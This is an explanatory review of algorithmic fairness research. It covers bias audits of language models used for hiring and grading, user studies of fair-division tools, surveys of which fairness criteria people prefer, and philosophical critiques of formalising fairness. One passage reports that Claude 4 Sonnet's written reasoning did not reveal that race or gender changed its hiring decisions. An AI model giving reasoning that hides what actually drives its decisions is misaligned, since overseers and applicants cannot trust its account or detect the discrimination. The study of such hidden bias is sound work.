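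Telling newer models to be fair has mixed effects. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance for people in India, found that a fairness instruction reduced bias for most models when the prompts were in English. The score for Sarvam 105B fell from 46.8 to 34.9, still a large disparity. The instruction made almost no difference to DeepSeek V3.2 and increased the bias of GLM 5.1.

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) examined models that grade call-centre staff, including Llama 4 Maverick and Nova Pro. Fairness instructions generally changed the paper's measures of bias by 2 to 6 points. The results also show why auditors need to repeat identical inputs. DeepSeek-R1 had an unfairness rate of 10.9%, but its judgements were inconsistent 9.0% of the time even when the input was identical. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a similar unfairness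 rate of 10.6% and no inconsistency, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

### Auditing the instructions people use

Audits are still the best way to find some kinds of discrimination. Nobody reading Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning would have learned that race or gender had changed its decisions, and no single applicant to a pymetrics position could have discovered its impact ratio. Auditors can also rerun the same test after a developer updates a model, or compare how fourteen models treat the same candidates.

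That comparison requires a fixed prompt, but recruiters don't all write the same one. The test of GPT-5.4-mini asked for a one-word answer with reasoning switched off. It gave the employer's name and location but didn't describe its culture or tell the model to be selective. The models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked nearly unbiased until the prompts became more realistic. GPT-5.4-mini might do better, but we can't tell from its result under one prompt.

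Auditors could instead sample prompts from actual use and report the range of results, including the worst. An employer with a narrower purpose could test its own prompt on its own job postings, prevent recruiters from editing the prompt, and repeat the audit whenever the prompt or model changes. This would make the audit much more informative about the employer's screening. But recruiters could no longer adapt the prompt to an unusual job, and some might paste the résumés into an ordinary chatbot that nobody has audited for hiring.

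## Surveys and interviews on what people count as fair

An audit can show that a system meets a fairness criterion, but researchers have to ask the people affected whether they think the result is fair. Some researchers have had people divide things using a provably fair algorithm and then asked what they thought of the outcome. Others have shown people hypothetical predictions and worked out which formal criterion best fits their answers.

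### Dividing rent, chores and snacks

Spliddit is a free website that uses algorithms from economics to divide things among people who share them. In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) had 55 people, in groups of two to five, use it to divide rent, household chores, snacks or the credit for a game they had played together. The snacks and the game's $10 prize were real, but the rent and chores were imaginary.

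Each task had its own guarantee. For rent, it was envy-freeness, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's room at that person's rent. Suppose Iris and Jon share a flat that costs $1,000. Iris values the large room at $600 and the small one at $400, while Jon values them at $700 and $300. If Jon takes the large room for $650 and Iris takes the small one for $350, each pays $50 less than they think their room is worth. If they swapped rooms and rents, each would pay $50 more than they think their new room is worth. For chores, the guarantee was that everyone would consider the workloads equal.

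On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the fairness of their own outcome at 5.0 on average and the group's at 4.9. Lee and Baykal emphasise that 30% of participants found their own outcome less than fair, and 36% found the group's less than fair. Those figures include everyone who chose 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the share who thought the outcome was unfair is smaller.

The most common reason for dissatisfaction was a different idea of fairness. About two thirds of participants considered an even split essential, even if everybody had got what they wanted. One who had received more than the others said that was nice, "but it's also not fair". Envy-freeness permits uneven splits. If Iris loves chocolate and Jon doesn't, she might get one chocolate bar and he four other snacks, and neither would want to swap.

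The input format caused other problems. Everyone had to divide the same 1,000 points among the snacks, so a person who hardly cared about snacks counted as much as one who cared a lot. For chores, the site asked how many times people would do one chore to avoid another, and someone who answered that they would rather cook ten times than dust once could skew the whole division. Other participants entered false preferences to get what they wanted or to help someone else. The algorithm's guarantees apply to the numbers people enter, so they hold even when those numbers misrepresent what people want.

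Some participants would have accepted less to help an older person, someone short of money or someone with a good reason for wanting an item. Spliddit assumes that everyone wants the most for themselves and gave them no way to record such wishes. But nine participants thought it was fairer than a discussion because it was objective, and 14 said it could spare people an awkward conversation.

In a second experiment, 103 people divided kitchen chores and then did them. About half used Spliddit, and the rest had up to ten minutes to talk. People who talked rated their own share at 6.0, compared with 4.8 for Spliddit users, and the gap in ratings of the group's result was even larger. Some of those who talked had volunteered for unpopular jobs. However, discussion received higher ratings for the group's result mainly from people who said they tended to lead groups, while the others rated the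 two methods about equally. Discussion may therefore seem fairest to the people who run it. One participant who had taken charge said this let them pick their tasks.

### Explanation and control

Discussion changed both who did which chore and how the group decided, so either could explain the higher ratings. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) came closer to separating these effects. In the study, 71 people in 23 groups used Spliddit to divide food they would keep. Participants rated the allocation when they first saw it, after seeing an explanation of the algorithm and a table of everyone's points, and after their group had a chance to discuss and change it. The averages below combine the paper's figures for people who were satisfied at first and people who weren't.

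| Average fairness rating (1 to 7) | Own share | Whole group's division |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation only | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| After the explanation | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| After the chance to change it | 6.0 | 5.9 |

Only five groups (22%) changed anything. If they were of average size, each member's rating would have had to rise by about four points to produce the final increase, which is barely possible on a seven-point scale. So much of the increase must have come from people whose food stayed the same.

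It's less clear why they changed their minds, because the chance to change the allocation was combined with a discussion and always came last. Seventeen participants said they had looked for a better division and realised there might not be one. Others valued hearing the reasons behind people's preferences.

Lee and colleagues report that the explanation raised ratings among people who were dissatisfied at first and lowered them among people who were satisfied. But people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. The interviews are better evidence that explanations can have both effects. Some people who had missed their first choice were reassured to see that everyone had received food of similar value to them. Others discovered that someone in their group had received food worth only about a third as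 many points as everyone else's.

The explanation also led twelve participants to blame any unfairness on whoever had entered the wrong numbers rather than on the algorithm. In one group, a participant wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, and that person wanted to accept it. The group dropped the idea after a third person pointed out that it would lower the giver's score, even though the score was meant to help them be fair.

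The style of an explanation also affects how fair people think an algorithm is. Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested four styles on more than 160 online workers and found that people considered some inherently less fair, while others could increase confidence in the algorithm's fairness. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) cites a study in which explanations made people think a news recommendation system was fairer. An organisation could therefore improve its fairness ratings by changing its explanations without changing how it treats anyone.

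### Which formal criterion people choose

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tried to identify the fairness criterion that best matches ordinary people's judgements. They recruited paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 100 to judge algorithms that predicted reoffending and 100 to judge algorithms that predicted skin cancer. Each question showed ten people's race, gender and true outcome, along with the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory. After at most 20 questions, the researchers calculated which of four criteria best fitted each person's choices.

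Demographic parity fitted the responses of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other criterion fitted more than 4%. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to care about error rates in criminal justice and equal accuracy in medicine.

Demographic parity is also the easiest of the four to check by eye, because it only requires counting predictions. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test with a menu that showed every disparity already calculated. Demographic parity still fitted 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. They describe both as majorities, but 9 of 20 is a minority. The ease of checking demographic parity may explain part of the cancer result.

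In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) found that no participant chose demographic parity. They held individual sessions of nearly two hours with people who had no expertise in AI, and analysed the choices of 26 of them. Each participant examined a credit-rating model, listed the characteristics on which it shouldn't discriminate, and picked a fairness criterion for each. Of the 128 choices, 31 were for counterfactual fairness, the most popular criterion, which in this study meant that the decision should stay the same if only that characteristic of the applicant changed. Another 28 were for criteria that participants devised themselves, mostly by combining existing ones. Equal opportunity got 20, equalized odds 10 and predictive parity at most three. Twenty of the 26 participants used different criteria for different characteristics.

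The two results may be compatible, because counterfactual fairness wasn't an option in the 2019 experiment. A person who thinks race should make no difference might have singled out the algorithm with the more uneven predictions because unevenness was the closest available sign of racial bias. With more time, more explanation and more options, the same person might have chosen counterfactual fairness.

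Luo and colleagues also asked how much unfairness people would accept. For several popular choices, the average answer was between 3% and 6%, much stricter than the 20% that the four-fifths rule allows. But participants didn't have to give anything up to choose a strict limit. The test data also covered only 200 applicants. If they were split into two equal groups and every applicant had a 70% chance of approval, the groups' approval rates could easily differ by up to 13 percentage points by chance.

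People's views on equality also depend on why groups differ, as Tong, Jung and colleagues found in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026). They asked 85 people about a hypothetical cancer-detection system. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three possible models for both races: one with 88% accuracy for both, one with 83% for both, and one with 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

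When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, participants preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants gave the highest average rating to the model that kept the difference. This is odd, because 88% accuracy for both races would help Race B without hurting Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original figures as a reference point.

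Participants most clearly preferred keeping the gap when the race with less training data had the more accurate model, so a shortage of data couldn't explain the gap. When the more accurate model also had more data, ratings of the three options didn't differ significantly. Participants seem to have been more willing to accept a gap they attributed to the difficulty of the task than one they attributed to poor data collection.

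Tong and colleagues present this as evidence about infra-marginality, the problem that error rates can differ between groups simply because the groups' underlying risks differ. But they varied accuracy and never told participants how common cancer was in each group, so the experiment can't show whether people would accept a bank approving groups of applicants at different rates because the groups repay at different rates.

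### Hypothetical cases and online samples

Hypothetical cases give people information they would rarely have in real life. Participants in Srivastava and colleagues' study could see every person's true outcome, but a rejected loan applicant usually sees only her own rejection, so she can't compare error rates.

People may also form their opinions during the study. Ten of Luo and colleagues' 26 participants changed their priorities as the session went on. Their later views could have been better considered, or they could have had no settled view to report. And people may not act on the views they express. In the follow-up interviews to the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness.

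The samples are also unusual. Of Srivastava and colleagues' participants, 74% were liberal, compared with 33% of the American population. The researchers found little difference between liberals and conservatives, but with only about 19 conservatives in each hundred participants, they could have missed a large one. Tong and colleagues recruited through a university's computing department, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn. Of the 380 people who began their survey, 186 didn't finish, and the researchers excluded more than half of the rest for reasons such as rushing or answering inconsistently. They also removed people who gave nearly the same rating to everything, though some of them may have considered the models equally fair.

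Luo and colleagues excluded four of their 30 recruits to keep the analysis focused on outcomes. These four thought a fair lender should simply judge whether each applicant could afford the loan, and they cared more about the information the model used than about its results for different groups. Their views are among the most relevant to whether any formal criterion for outcomes expresses what people mean by fairness.

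### Whether perceived fairness is evidence of fairness

Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate criterion is the one that "reflects people's idea of fairness in the given context". Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, objects that this assumes people are good judges of fairness and broadly agree about it. A segregated town's schools would have been unfair even if most residents had said in a survey that they were fair.

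There is evidence against both assumptions. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told 579 Mechanical Turk workers that an algorithm had assessed them for a qualification that leads to better-paid tasks, but passed or failed them at random. Some workers saw error rates that were nearly equal across groups, and others saw large differences, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Failing lowered workers' fairness ratings by about 1.0 point out of 7, while unequal error rates lowered them by only 0.4.

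This looks like self-interest, but some of it may be reasonable. Most workers had expected to pass, and a good worker who fails has some evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes. One of the six questions behind the fairness rating was whether the algorithm would make mistakes. But failing also lowered ratings among workers who had expected to fail, which is harder to explain this way.

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people. Participants across the political spectrum approved of algorithms that ignored demographic groups and condemned those that favoured the privileged. They disagreed about algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups. Liberals and racial minorities rated these as highly as the neutral ones, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial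 group rated them as badly as the discriminatory ones.

Cooper suggests giving more weight to the community most affected by a decision. This would help when outsiders don't understand what is at stake, but the people most affected also have the strongest personal interest in the answer. Researchers can reduce the influence of that interest by asking people before they know their own result, as Luo and colleagues did. However, people who have never been refused a loan may underestimate the harm a refusal does.

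Designers choosing between incompatible criteria still have reason to consider what people think. If nobody affected by a criterion endorses it, the designer needs another defence, such as a legal requirement or evidence that it prevents harm. A hospital might defend a criterion that reduces missed cancers in a neglected group by pointing to the lives it would save, even if surveyed patients favoured a different one. A bank that adopts demographic parity against the wishes of applicants in every group would need a comparable argument.

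The reasons people give are often more useful than their ratings, because other people can check them. One participant in Lee and colleagues' experiment thought another should get an item after hearing that she wanted it for a flight. Spliddit had no place to enter that reason, which is true whether or not either participant was a good judge of fairness.

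## Arguments about the limits of formalisation

Critics of formal fairness criteria disagree about how far the criteria can be repaired, and people often conflate three conclusions. The first is that current formulas are poor, which leaves room for better ones. The second is that every formula is incomplete, so there will always be something to add. For example, if a designer gave Spliddit a box where people say why they want an item, somebody would then ask for a box for something else, such as who did the washing-up last week. The third and most radical conclusion is that formalising fairness does harm. Incompleteness doesn't imply harm, since a street map leaves out almost everything about a city and people still find their way with it.

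### Five abstraction traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that calling a model itself fair is a category error. They reason that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that a formal criterion describes only a technical part of such a system, because designers abstract away whatever surrounds the model. They describe five "traps" that lead designers into this error.

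| Trap | What designers fail to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Model the whole system that is supposed to be fair | A vendor guarantees a small racial disparity at certain risk thresholds, but judges follow the tool only some of the time |
| Portability | Check that a method made for one setting suits another | A court adopts a method developed for picking good job applicants |
| Formalism | Account for the full meaning of fairness | Firing someone can be legal or illegal depending on the reason, though the outcome is the same |
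| Ripple effect | Foresee how a tool changes people's behaviour and values | Judges who see risk scores think more about dangerousness and less about rehabilitation |
| Solutionism | Consider that the best solution may not involve technology | A county builds a bail tool when it could release everyone charged with a nonviolent offence |

"Category error" is too strong, because it makes sense to test a car's brakes even though a driver can still crash. The framing trap does show that a guarantee about the model may not carry over to the decision. Selbst and colleagues warned that such a guarantee might be worthless if a judge departed from the recommendations in a biased pattern. Ge and colleagues later addressed this problem by including the judge in their model. This is roughly what Selbst and colleagues recommend, which is that designers analyse at least one social element together with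 the technical one. The framing and portability traps are therefore reasons to think that current formulas are poor. Their remedies are in tension, though, because a model that includes one court's habits is harder to reuse in another.

Evidence from Virginia gives some support to the ripple effect. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven rationales for punishment, and a risk score serves mainly one of them, keeping dangerous people off the streets. After Virginia adopted its score, courts became less merciful to young defendants, though judges resisted much of this shift. The score predicted risk without a fairness criterion, so the example counts more against risk scoring than against formal fairness.

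### What mathematics can't settle

The formalism trap contains two arguments. The simpler one is that designers need moral or political reasons to choose between incompatible criteria, because a proof can show what follows from a criterion but not which kind of unfairness matters more. For example, if software that screens CVs wrongly advances a candidate, the employer wastes an interview, but if it wrongly rejects one, that person loses their chance at the job. In criminal justice, a false positive may keep someone locked up.

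This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that any formula is poor. A court might choose equal false positive rates for good moral reasons, and the formula might express those reasons well.

The more ambitious argument is that fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable, and that a mathematical definition removes all three features. American employment law illustrates how fairness is procedural. Failing the four-fifths rule is only the first step in a case. The employer can then argue that its test is job-related and necessary for the business, and the plaintiff can reply that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative. The impact ratio used in the four-fifths rule doesn't cover these later steps.

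Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* describes a report by the computer scientist Hilde Weerts for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Weerts argues that fairness methods can measure how many more men than women a hiring algorithm selects, but can't determine whether the difference is justified or which population to compare it with. She adds that there are "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men and women, and many of them may not serve the reason for wanting equality.

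However, procedure and context are smaller obstacles to formalisation than they sound. Deferred acceptance is a procedure for assigning pupils to schools, and economists have proved that no pupil can gain by misreporting their preferences. A designer can also use different criteria in courts and in hiring. The objections about procedure and context show that current formulas are poor, and perhaps that some parts of a legal case need a judge.

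Contestability raises a further objection. If people can legitimately change their minds about what fairness requires, software with a built-in formula will keep applying one side's view after the debate has moved on. The four-fifths rule has become an example. It belongs to the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025 an executive order told US federal agencies to stop relying on that doctrine as far as possible, and in December the Justice Department rescinded some of its own regulations to comply, as Banks (2026) recounts. Yet New York City still requires auditors to calculate impact ratios.

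Statutes also fix a definition until a legislature amends them, and few people oppose writing statutes for that reason. The people affected need to know about a definition and have some way to change it, so contestability is a reason to keep formulas open to revision. Selbst and colleagues agree that avoiding the formalism trap doesn't require rejecting mathematics.

### Internalism

Revising a formula may not be enough if designers keep making the same kind of omission. Green and Viljoen (2020), in *Algorithmic Realism*, argue that they will, because of a habit they call internalism: recognising only the considerations that the language of algorithms can express, such as accuracy and efficiency. Their argument is roughly this:

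1. An algorithm needs a mathematical statement of its inputs, outputs and goals.
2. Designers treat whatever is outside that statement as fixed.
3. Adding a social value to the statement doesn't change how they treat everything that is still outside.
4. So adding values to the model can't remove the tendency.

Green and Viljoen call this kind of repair "formalist incorporation". They cite a paper about an algorithm that a community had blocked. The paper proposed modelling the families' concerns as additional objectives. That could work if a family objects to a long bus ride, but it can't if they object to an algorithm making the decision at all.

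The second premise is the weakest, because it describes what designers usually do and not what they have to do. Green and Viljoen point to papers on reoffending that treat the crime rate as a constraint nobody can influence. They also describe traffic models that left out the extra driving wider roads encourage, and so predicted that widening roads would reduce congestion. These examples show that some models are poor, but a modeller can fix both mistakes. Penn and Patty let behaviour change in response to a decision rule, and transport planners can estimate how much extra driving a new road will cause.

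The rest of the argument still holds, because the improved model will also leave something out. A bail tool can balance crime against unnecessary detention, but it has no setting for abolishing pretrial detention. This is good evidence that every formula is incomplete. A caseworker's manual is incomplete too, though, and Green and Viljoen accept that every method needs boundaries. They say that formalism is not intrinsically bad and can make complex problems tractable.

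Green and Viljoen draw their proposed remedy from legal history. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. Critics known as legal realists objected that judges were deducing decisions from general principles without looking at actual working conditions. The realists kept legal rules but added questions about consequences to legal reasoning. Green and Viljoen want computer scientists to expand their methods in the same way.

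### Proxies and the things they stand for

Even a model that included every relevant consideration would depend on measurements. Malik (2020) argues in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* that people can almost never measure what they care about in social systems. Models learn from measurements, so they learn about proxies, and a model can do well on a proxy while failing on what people care about.

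Malik gives the example of a major healthcare company's model that Obermeyer and co-authors examined in 2019. The model was meant to identify patients who needed care, but it predicted how much their care would cost. The health system spends less on Black patients than on others who are equally sick, so the model gave Black patients lower priority.

Some fairness criteria can fail to detect a disparity when the predicted outcome, Y, is a poor proxy for need. Suppose 40 of 100 Black patients and 40 of 100 white patients are seriously ill. Of these, 24 Black patients and 36 white patients have high costs, and nobody else does. If Y is high costs, a model that predicts Y perfectly selects those 60 patients and satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity. But it selects 60% of the seriously ill Black patients and 90% of the seriously ill white patients. Demographic parity would reveal the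 disparity because it doesn't use Y, even though many researchers consider it the cruder criterion.

The argument is stronger against particular formulas than against formulas in general. Obermeyer and co-authors discovered the problem by comparing costs with other measures of health, which were also proxies. People need proxies too. A loan officer can't observe creditworthiness directly, although she can ask an applicant why a payment was late and may have a fuller idea of what she is looking for. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) notes that models' proxies are often very different from how people think about qualities such as a teacher's effectiveness.

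A footnote in Malik's paper complicates the argument about proxies when it is applied to fairness itself. Illness exists whether or not anybody measures it, and it produces symptoms. Malik suggests that values may be different, because they are standards that people judge by. If so, the argument applies to Y, but a fairness criterion does not mismeasure some hidden quantity of fairness, and critics need another argument to show that the criterion falls short.

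### Where the groups come from

Most criteria also require someone to sort people into groups. Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, draws on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who studied why Black women lost employment discrimination cases. They lost partly because courts compared them with Black men when the claim was about race and with white women when it was about sex.

A formula can repeat this mistake. Suppose 50 Black men, 50 Black women, 50 white men and 50 white women apply for jobs. The employer hires 30 of the Black men, 30 of the white women, and 10 from each of the other two groups. It has hired 40% of the applicants of each race and 40% of each sex, but only 20% of the Black women.

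Checking every combination of attributes would find this disadvantage. Hoffmann argues that such a check still isn't intersectional in Crenshaw's sense. Intersectionality is about how institutions produce social categories and rank the people in them, while the check takes the categories as given, so it can't show how the disadvantage arises.

Hoffmann is right about what the test measures, but finding a disparity is useful even without an explanation. A Black woman suing this employer would want a court to see the 20% figure. The argument shows that group criteria are incomplete, and Hoffmann says the limits aren't absolute or impossible to overcome.

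Hoffmann also objects that equal error rates can hide unequal harm, because people with more money and time can more easily contest a mistake. Suppose a system wrongly flags ten people in each of two groups. If five people in the first group appeal successfully and only one in the second does, five people in the first group and nine in the second still bear the consequences. A designer could fix this criterion by counting only the errors that remain after appeals.

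Other assumptions behind group criteria are harder to fix. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so an employer with 4,096 applicants would have an average of four in each, far too few to compare. The employer would also need to know attributes such as sexual orientation, which many applicants have good reason to keep private. Some attributes, such as disability, don't divide neatly into categories, and an auditor can test only for biases that somebody has thought of.

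Individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly, avoids sorting people into groups. But it needs an unbiased way to measure how similar two people are. A bank with such a measure could use it to decide whom to lend to, so it would already have solved the fairness problem.

### Relational equality

Some harms don't involve distributing anything. Hoffmann mentions the degrading results that Google's search engine once returned for "black girls", which no change in who gets loans or jobs would fix. Such harms are central to relational equality, a view developed by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. In a 1999 essay, she argued that the point of equality is for people to live together as equals, without some dominating or looking down on others, rather than to divide goods evenly for its own sake. Fish and Stark say that a modeller who wants relational equality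 can't simply apply a statistical measure of how a system distributes something between groups.

The argument is clearest when the distribution is already equal. Suppose a bank approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default in both group A and group B, on the same terms. But it asks every applicant from group B for a letter from someone in group A vouching for their character, and they all get one. Equalized odds holds, but people in B depend on the goodwill of people in A whenever they need to borrow.

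A designer could add a rule against such letters, so part of relational equality can be formalised. But she would need to know which practices people find demeaning, and that depends on history and changes over time. A question about an applicant's family might seem friendly in one town and insulting in another. Distribution also affects people's standing, since those who can never get a loan may come to depend on those who can. Anderson's view therefore gives designers a reason to look beyond distributive criteria, but those criteria still matter.

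### Values as hypotheses

These criticisms mostly assume that designers know which value they want but have trouble expressing it. *Values as hypotheses* (JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves, 2015) questions that assumption and rejects a common method in which designers identify a value and then apply it to a product. Following the philosopher John Dewey, it holds that a value remains a hypothesis until people confirm it by acting on it.

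JafariNaimi's *Values as Hypotheses* describes how the same value can be helpful in one situation and unhelpful in another. If so, designers can't work out everything a value requires before they face a situation that calls for action. They should use the value to examine what is happening and what they could do, and expect their understanding of the value to change as they go.

In Amsterdam's welfare project, officials settled on an idea of fairness and chose a formula to match. If they had treated that idea as a hypothesis, they might have taken the Participation Council's objection to using any algorithm as evidence against their idea.

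A hypothesis is only useful if something can count against it, and it's unclear what could count against a value. Welfare applicants, caseworkers and taxpayers may react differently to the same pilot, and somebody has to decide whose reaction matters. Fish and Stark are sympathetic to the approach, but they ask whether a modeller's sense that a design fits a value is enough, and propose criteria to guide that judgement. The approach is also open to abuse, because an official who can reinterpret fairness in every case can easily find a reason to favour a friend. A fixed rule gives applicants something to hold the official to.

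The argument is a good reason not to treat any formula as final, but writing one down is still useful because a precise hypothesis is easier to test. Amsterdam could tell that its pilot had failed because it had decided in advance which numbers to look at.

### The case for formal models

Abebe and co-authors (2020), whose work is discussed by Malik and by Fish and Stark, argue that computing can support social change by diagnosing problems, formalising them, and rebutting false claims. Building a model forces somebody to write down what counts as success and which errors matter. Other people can then read those choices and object to them, which they can't do if a judge never states her aims. Abebe and co-authors conclude that algorithms may help to "lay bare the stakes of decision-making".

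Jon Kleinberg and another group of co-authors make a related argument about discrimination law. People who discriminate often conceal their reasons or don't know them, so discrimination is hard to prove. An investigator can examine an algorithm's data and objective, then run the algorithm again with one fact changed. They also argue that algorithms let people quantify the trade-offs between goals, such as fairness and low crime.

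There is good evidence that formal methods can expose problems. Karvonen and Marks found hiring bias that did not appear in the model's written reasoning, and economists identified the flaw in Boston's walk-zone priority. Amsterdam found its caseworkers' bias by measuring their errors.

But exposure depends on access to systems and their data. Most large companies in New York City published no audit of their hiring tools, and outsiders can't rerun a system that its owner keeps secret. Banks writes that the US administration has moved to erase data needed to detect discrimination, and without records of race nobody can compare approval rates by race. Green and Viljoen add that an algorithm clarifies only the trade-offs inside the model. A bail tool may quantify crime and detention but not due process. They are right, but clarifying some trade-offs doesn't stop people from arguing about the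 others.

Malik is more sceptical that numbers change anything. One success was the Clark doll experiments of the 1940s, which provided evidence in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregation caused psychological harm. But Malik also cites experiments in which showing people extreme racial disparities may have increased their support for the policies behind those disparities. And people who dislike a statistical finding can usually dispute the model. When an American regulator used statistics to argue that car lenders were discriminating, the industry's advocates called the regulator's method "essentially sophisticated guesses". Malik points out that one could say the same of the models the industry uses for its own benefit.

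In *Towards a Just Theory of Measurement*, Andrus and Gilbert (2019) accept much of the criticism and suggest a different use for machine learning. An institution would use a model to find out where its own measures fail, rather than build a fair principle into the model. In the healthcare case, the hospital would learn that spending is a poor guide to illness. It could then change how it identifies patients who need help, with or without an algorithm.

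Critics of formal models also have to consider what would replace them. Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's unaided assessment of a defendant is full of opportunities for bias. Virginia's judges and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment showed signs of bias too. People also overlook things and rely on proxies, so the fact that formulas are incomplete isn't enough to show that unaided judgement is better.

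Malik argues that qualitative research can reveal what an experience means to someone in a way that statistics can't, but notes that it is hard to generalise from and can be more invasive than surveillance. Malik favours combining the two approaches, but warns that doing this well takes people with very different training.

### When formalising does harm

A critic who claims that formalising is harmful has to show that a formula makes things worse than a realistic alternative would. This can happen, for example, when people stop looking for unfairness once a system contains a formula for fairness. Selbst and colleagues call this rhetorical closure, a term from the sociology of technology for declaring a problem solved and moving on.

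A formula can also direct effort towards the wrong goal. Researchers showed that facial analysis systems were less accurate for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned men. According to Green and Viljoen, the main response was to try to make the systems less biased, and in one case this involved targeting homeless people of colour to collect images of their faces. Closing the accuracy gap would not address the uses of facial recognition that its critics oppose, and a good test result might make those uses look legitimate.

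Malik also warns that institutions may refuse to believe people who can't prove their experiences with statistics. This is especially unjust if only marginalised groups have to provide such proof. A court or employer could avoid this harm by accepting testimony as well as numbers. When statisticians studied graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, they found no evidence of bias in favour of men after accounting for the departments people applied to. But they had to assume that male and female applicants were equally qualified. Malik points out that researchers could also have asked women in the programmes how their departments treated them.

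These examples show that formalising can do harm, but not how often it does. Whether it does harm in a given place depends heavily on who uses the formula. Weerts told Cursor that, in Amnesty International's view, the Dutch government has so clearly shown it can't use fraud-detection algorithms properly that it might be better to stop altogether. That argument would hold even if the mathematics were perfect. Weerts partly agrees, but thinks a system could work in some cases if its makers did it right. She also questions whether it would be worth the cost of maintaining the algorithm and involving the necessary experts, and suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place.

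## Proposed criteria for value fidelity

Even if every formula leaves something out, some represent a value better than others, and a bank or court still has to choose one. Researchers have proposed several standards for judging the formulas. Some of these standards apply to the designers' work, others to the measurements or to people's final decisions.

### Four reflexive values

Fish and Stark start from two conditions, that a model bears a reasonable relation to the value and that its purpose supports that value. A model can meet one and fail the other. For example, a bank might use a rule with equal true positive rates to decide who sees advertisements for very expensive loans. The rule could bear a reasonable relation to fairness, but its purpose would do little to support fairness. If a bank allocated ordinary loans by lottery to be fair, the purpose would support fairness, but the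 lottery would not bear a reasonable relation to it.

Neither condition comes with a test, so they add four "reflexive values" to guide designers. In reflexive design, designers examine both the finished product and their own choices, including whom they consulted and what they assumed.

Value fidelity is how well a model's mechanisms represent a value as it appears in human practice. It is assessed continually in the setting where people use the model, rather than reported as a score. A bank would therefore have to reassess a fairness rule borrowed from university admissions. Designers also have to say what they mean by the value. A bank, for example, would have to decide whether it owes fairness to everyone who needs a loan or only to people who would repay. Equal opportunity is a plausible model of the second idea but a poor one of the first, because it excludes everyone who would default.

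The second value is accuracy, or "appropriate accuracy", as Fish and Stark call it on a poster about their framework. Besides aiming for correct predictions, designers have to check that each variable stands for what its name suggests and that the mathematics resembles the real process. If a bank counts people as repayers because they missed no payments in the first six months, the label is inaccurate even if the model predicts it perfectly. But Fish and Stark think a simple model that its designers have thought through and can explain is more likely to support a value than a complicated one.

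Value legibility is the degree to which morally important effects are represented in the model or addressed in some other way. The lending rule has no variable for the harm a default does to the borrower. The bank should account for that harm, either by adding a variable or by leaving the rule alone and offering smaller loans to people at high risk. This criterion partly answers Green and Viljoen's worry about putting social values into formulas, because designers don't have to express every concern mathematically.

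Value contestation means treating the value judgements built into a model as open to dispute by the people it affects. Fish and Stark stress that designers always take part in these disputes. A designer who uses police records to measure crime has already accepted other people's decisions about what to record. A bank that counts an unpaid hospital bill as a missed payment has taken a position on what makes someone a bad borrower, and an applicant should be able to challenge it.

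### Before, during and after design

The method begins before anyone writes code. Fish and Stark want the people most affected by a system to represent their own interests, because a few designers with similar backgrounds are unlikely to guess those interests correctly. The team then sets its goals and decides whether to build the system at all, which may be the most important decision.

That decision is difficult because designers shouldn't build a system without considering its consequences, but they often can't know the consequences until they have built it. No experiment can test what a system should do, so a designer can always redefine fairness to match whatever the system does. Fish and Stark suggest writing down specific goals in advance and testing the system against them later. If the goal is equality, for instance, the team has to say equality of what. An obvious conflict between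 the goals and the proposed method is a strong sign that the project should stop.

During design, the team chooses variables and categories to represent a messy situation, and these choices can determine whether fairness criteria conflict. Suppose 60% of group A's loan applicants would repay, all on time. In group B, 40% would repay on time and another 20% would repay late because their wages are irregular. If late repayment counts as default, the base rates are 60% in A and 40% in B, and the criteria conflict. If it counts as repayment, both base rates are 60% and the conflict disappears.

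Selbst and colleagues advise designers to include more of the social setting in the model. Fish and Stark sympathise, but point out that even interactions between two people are exceedingly hard to model. A larger model that describes loan officers poorly might be no better than one that leaves them out. Fish and Stark would rather designers look for anything that could violate their values and make sure it is visible.

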